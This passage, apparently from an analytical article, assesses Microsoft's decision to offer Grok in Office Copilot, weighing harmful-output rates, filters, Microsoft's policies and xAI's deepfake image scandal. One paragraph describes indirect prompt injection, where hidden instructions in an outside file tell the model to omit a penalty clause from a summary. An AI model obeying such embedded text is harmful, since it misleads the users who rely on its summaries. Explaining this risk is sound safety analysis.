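However, they do not show that Grok often produces harmful text in normal use. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 ordinary office requests and Grok to 5 in 100,000. A company that sent 200,000 requests a year would get about 2 harmful answers from the first model and 10 from Grok. A filter that caught 80% of them would let through fewer than 1 from the first model and about 2 from Grok. Grok's rate would still be five times higher, but most employees would never see a harmful answer from either model.

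Real filters may not work equally well on every kind of harm, as the one in this example does. Microsoft warns in its Grok 4.3 entry that the model may produce kinds of harm that Azure's filter does not cover. It tells developers to run their own evaluations and says the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks."

In an office, the less obvious failures may matter most. A manager would notice praise for Hitler in a letter, but might not notice that a summary of job applications was slightly less favourable to one ethnic group. A file from outside the company could also contain hidden instructions to the model, such as to omit a penalty clause from a summary. This attack resembles a jailbreak but comes from the document rather than the user. Microsoft's warnings do not specifically mention this kind of attack, so a company would have to test Grok's resistance to it separately.

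The version of Grok in Office may be safer than the ones in the table. SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Deutscher reported safety upgrades in Grok 4.7. When GitHub added Grok 4.6, it described the model's results on coding tasks but not its safety. xAI announced that Grok 4.6 is also on Microsoft Foundry, so an administrator can check its catalogue entry there to see whether Microsoft's warning still applies. But Microsoft would first have to confirm that Office uses Grok 4.6.

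### Has Microsoft followed its own rules?

Microsoft's defence is based on the tests and Responsible AI reviews that Quintet reported, and on the limits of the preview, which is small, off by default and controlled by administrators.

These limits fit Microsoft's published approach to AI. Its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook made public in 2022, requires teams to assess a system's possible effects on people before release and to show that it is fit for its intended uses. A small preview is a sensible way to find problems that testers missed. In its technical documentation, Microsoft says it applies responsible-AI principles and safety evaluations to all the AI services integrated with its online services. It says only that outside suppliers "may also have" their own evaluations.

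Keeping Grok off by default protects companies that never change the setting, but it leaves the decision to administrators, who know much less about the model than Microsoft does. Developers can read a blunt safety warning before they choose Grok 4.3 on Azure. Reports of the September announcement mention no similar warning for Office administrators, only that Microsoft tests its models.

Microsoft does not appear to have published several things that an administrator would need to judge those tests:

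- the version of Grok it tested for Office
- how that version compared with GPT and Claude inside Copilot
- what result would have led Microsoft to reject it
- whether the tests covered hidden instructions in files

Microsoft published some of this for developers, including safety benchmarks for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, so it could reasonably do the same for Office customers.

Microsoft's policy on sexual images is stricter than anything in the preview's terms. It bans using Microsoft's services to create or share intimate images of someone without their permission, including realistic AI-generated ones. The policy covers an employee who misuses Copilot, but not what people do with Grok on X. Microsoft can therefore buy a text model from SpaceXAI without breaking the policy, even though the two companies have very different records on such images.

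Microsoft's standards for suppliers are more relevant to its choice of SpaceXAI. Its Supplier Code of Conduct requires suppliers to obey the law and respect human rights. SpaceXAI's image tool made sexual images of real women and children, which raises the question of whether the company meets either requirement. The checks that subprocessors must pass cover security, privacy and compliance, and a company could do well on data security despite poor safeguards in an image tool that Microsoft does not use. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it considered the scandal when it approved SpaceXAI, or whether it set any conditions.

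### Is Microsoft rewarding a supplier with weak safeguards?

Critics could argue that SpaceXAI let its image tool cause so much harm that it should not gain a place in the world's best-known office software. This argument is based on how SpaceXAI behaved and what Microsoft gives it, so it applies even if Grok is not dangerous in Word.

xAI had warnings months before the flood of images in December 2025. Euronews noted that Grok Imagine had faced criticism over sexual deepfakes since its launch that August. xAI's terms banned pornography that used real people's likenesses, but the tool reportedly generated nude videos of the singer Taylor Swift without anyone asking for nudity.

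xAI's later restrictions did not end the criticism. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Hosting old images is different from generating new ones, so the finding does not prove that the January measures had failed. But it suggests that xAI was still slow to deal with the existing images three months before Microsoft's announcement.

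For now, SpaceXAI probably benefits mainly by gaining credibility with cautious buyers. Few people can use the preview, so Microsoft's payments are likely to be small.

Microsoft could reply that it is buying a different product. The senators who wrote to Apple and Google wanted them to remove the apps people could use to make the images, whereas Microsoft offers a model that writes text. This is a good reason to treat Microsoft less harshly than an app store. But Grok's developer decides how much to spend on safety in both products, so its handling of the image tools is evidence about how it might handle the text model.

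Microsoft could also point out that the British and EU investigations have produced no findings against Grok or X on the images, and that the American lawsuits are unresolved. It would be unfair to treat the allegations as proven. But Microsoft does not need a court ruling to choose its suppliers, and it is not seriously disputed that Grok posted sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, or that the number fell sharply once the company behind it restricted the tool.

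The best argument for working with SpaceXAI is that a large customer can push it to improve. Microsoft did this to some extent with Grok 4, when it delayed a wide release and spent a month on safety work with xAI. It seems to have reacted less strongly to the images. On 19 February 2026, Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio, five weeks after X announced its main restrictions and while several investigations were open. The difference makes sense if Microsoft was considering only its own products, because the antisemitic posts, unlike the images, raised doubts about the text model. But it also suggests that Microsoft was not pushing xAI to change how it handled images.

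If Microsoft had refused to offer Grok, SpaceXAI would not have been forced to fix its image tools, because it has other customers and sells Grok directly. Microsoft probably has the most influence now, while Grok is in a small preview and SpaceXAI wants a general release. Microsoft could require an outside test of Grok's image safeguards, including in the app and on the website, before that release, but there is no public sign that it has.

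Customers would also have lost little if Microsoft had waited. They already had GPT and usually Claude, which are both stronger than Grok on at least some office work. Microsoft has commercial reasons to want another supplier, but they don't explain why it had to add Grok before the main cases were resolved.

Microsoft's limits on the preview are a reasonable way to handle the risk inside Copilot, provided that it also publishes its safety results for the version of Grok it uses. They do not address the objection to Microsoft doing business with SpaceXAI, because administrators can decide only whether to use Grok. Given that objection, Microsoft should have waited or set public conditions on the image tools before adding Grok to Office, though the objection is not strong enough to require a permanent refusal.
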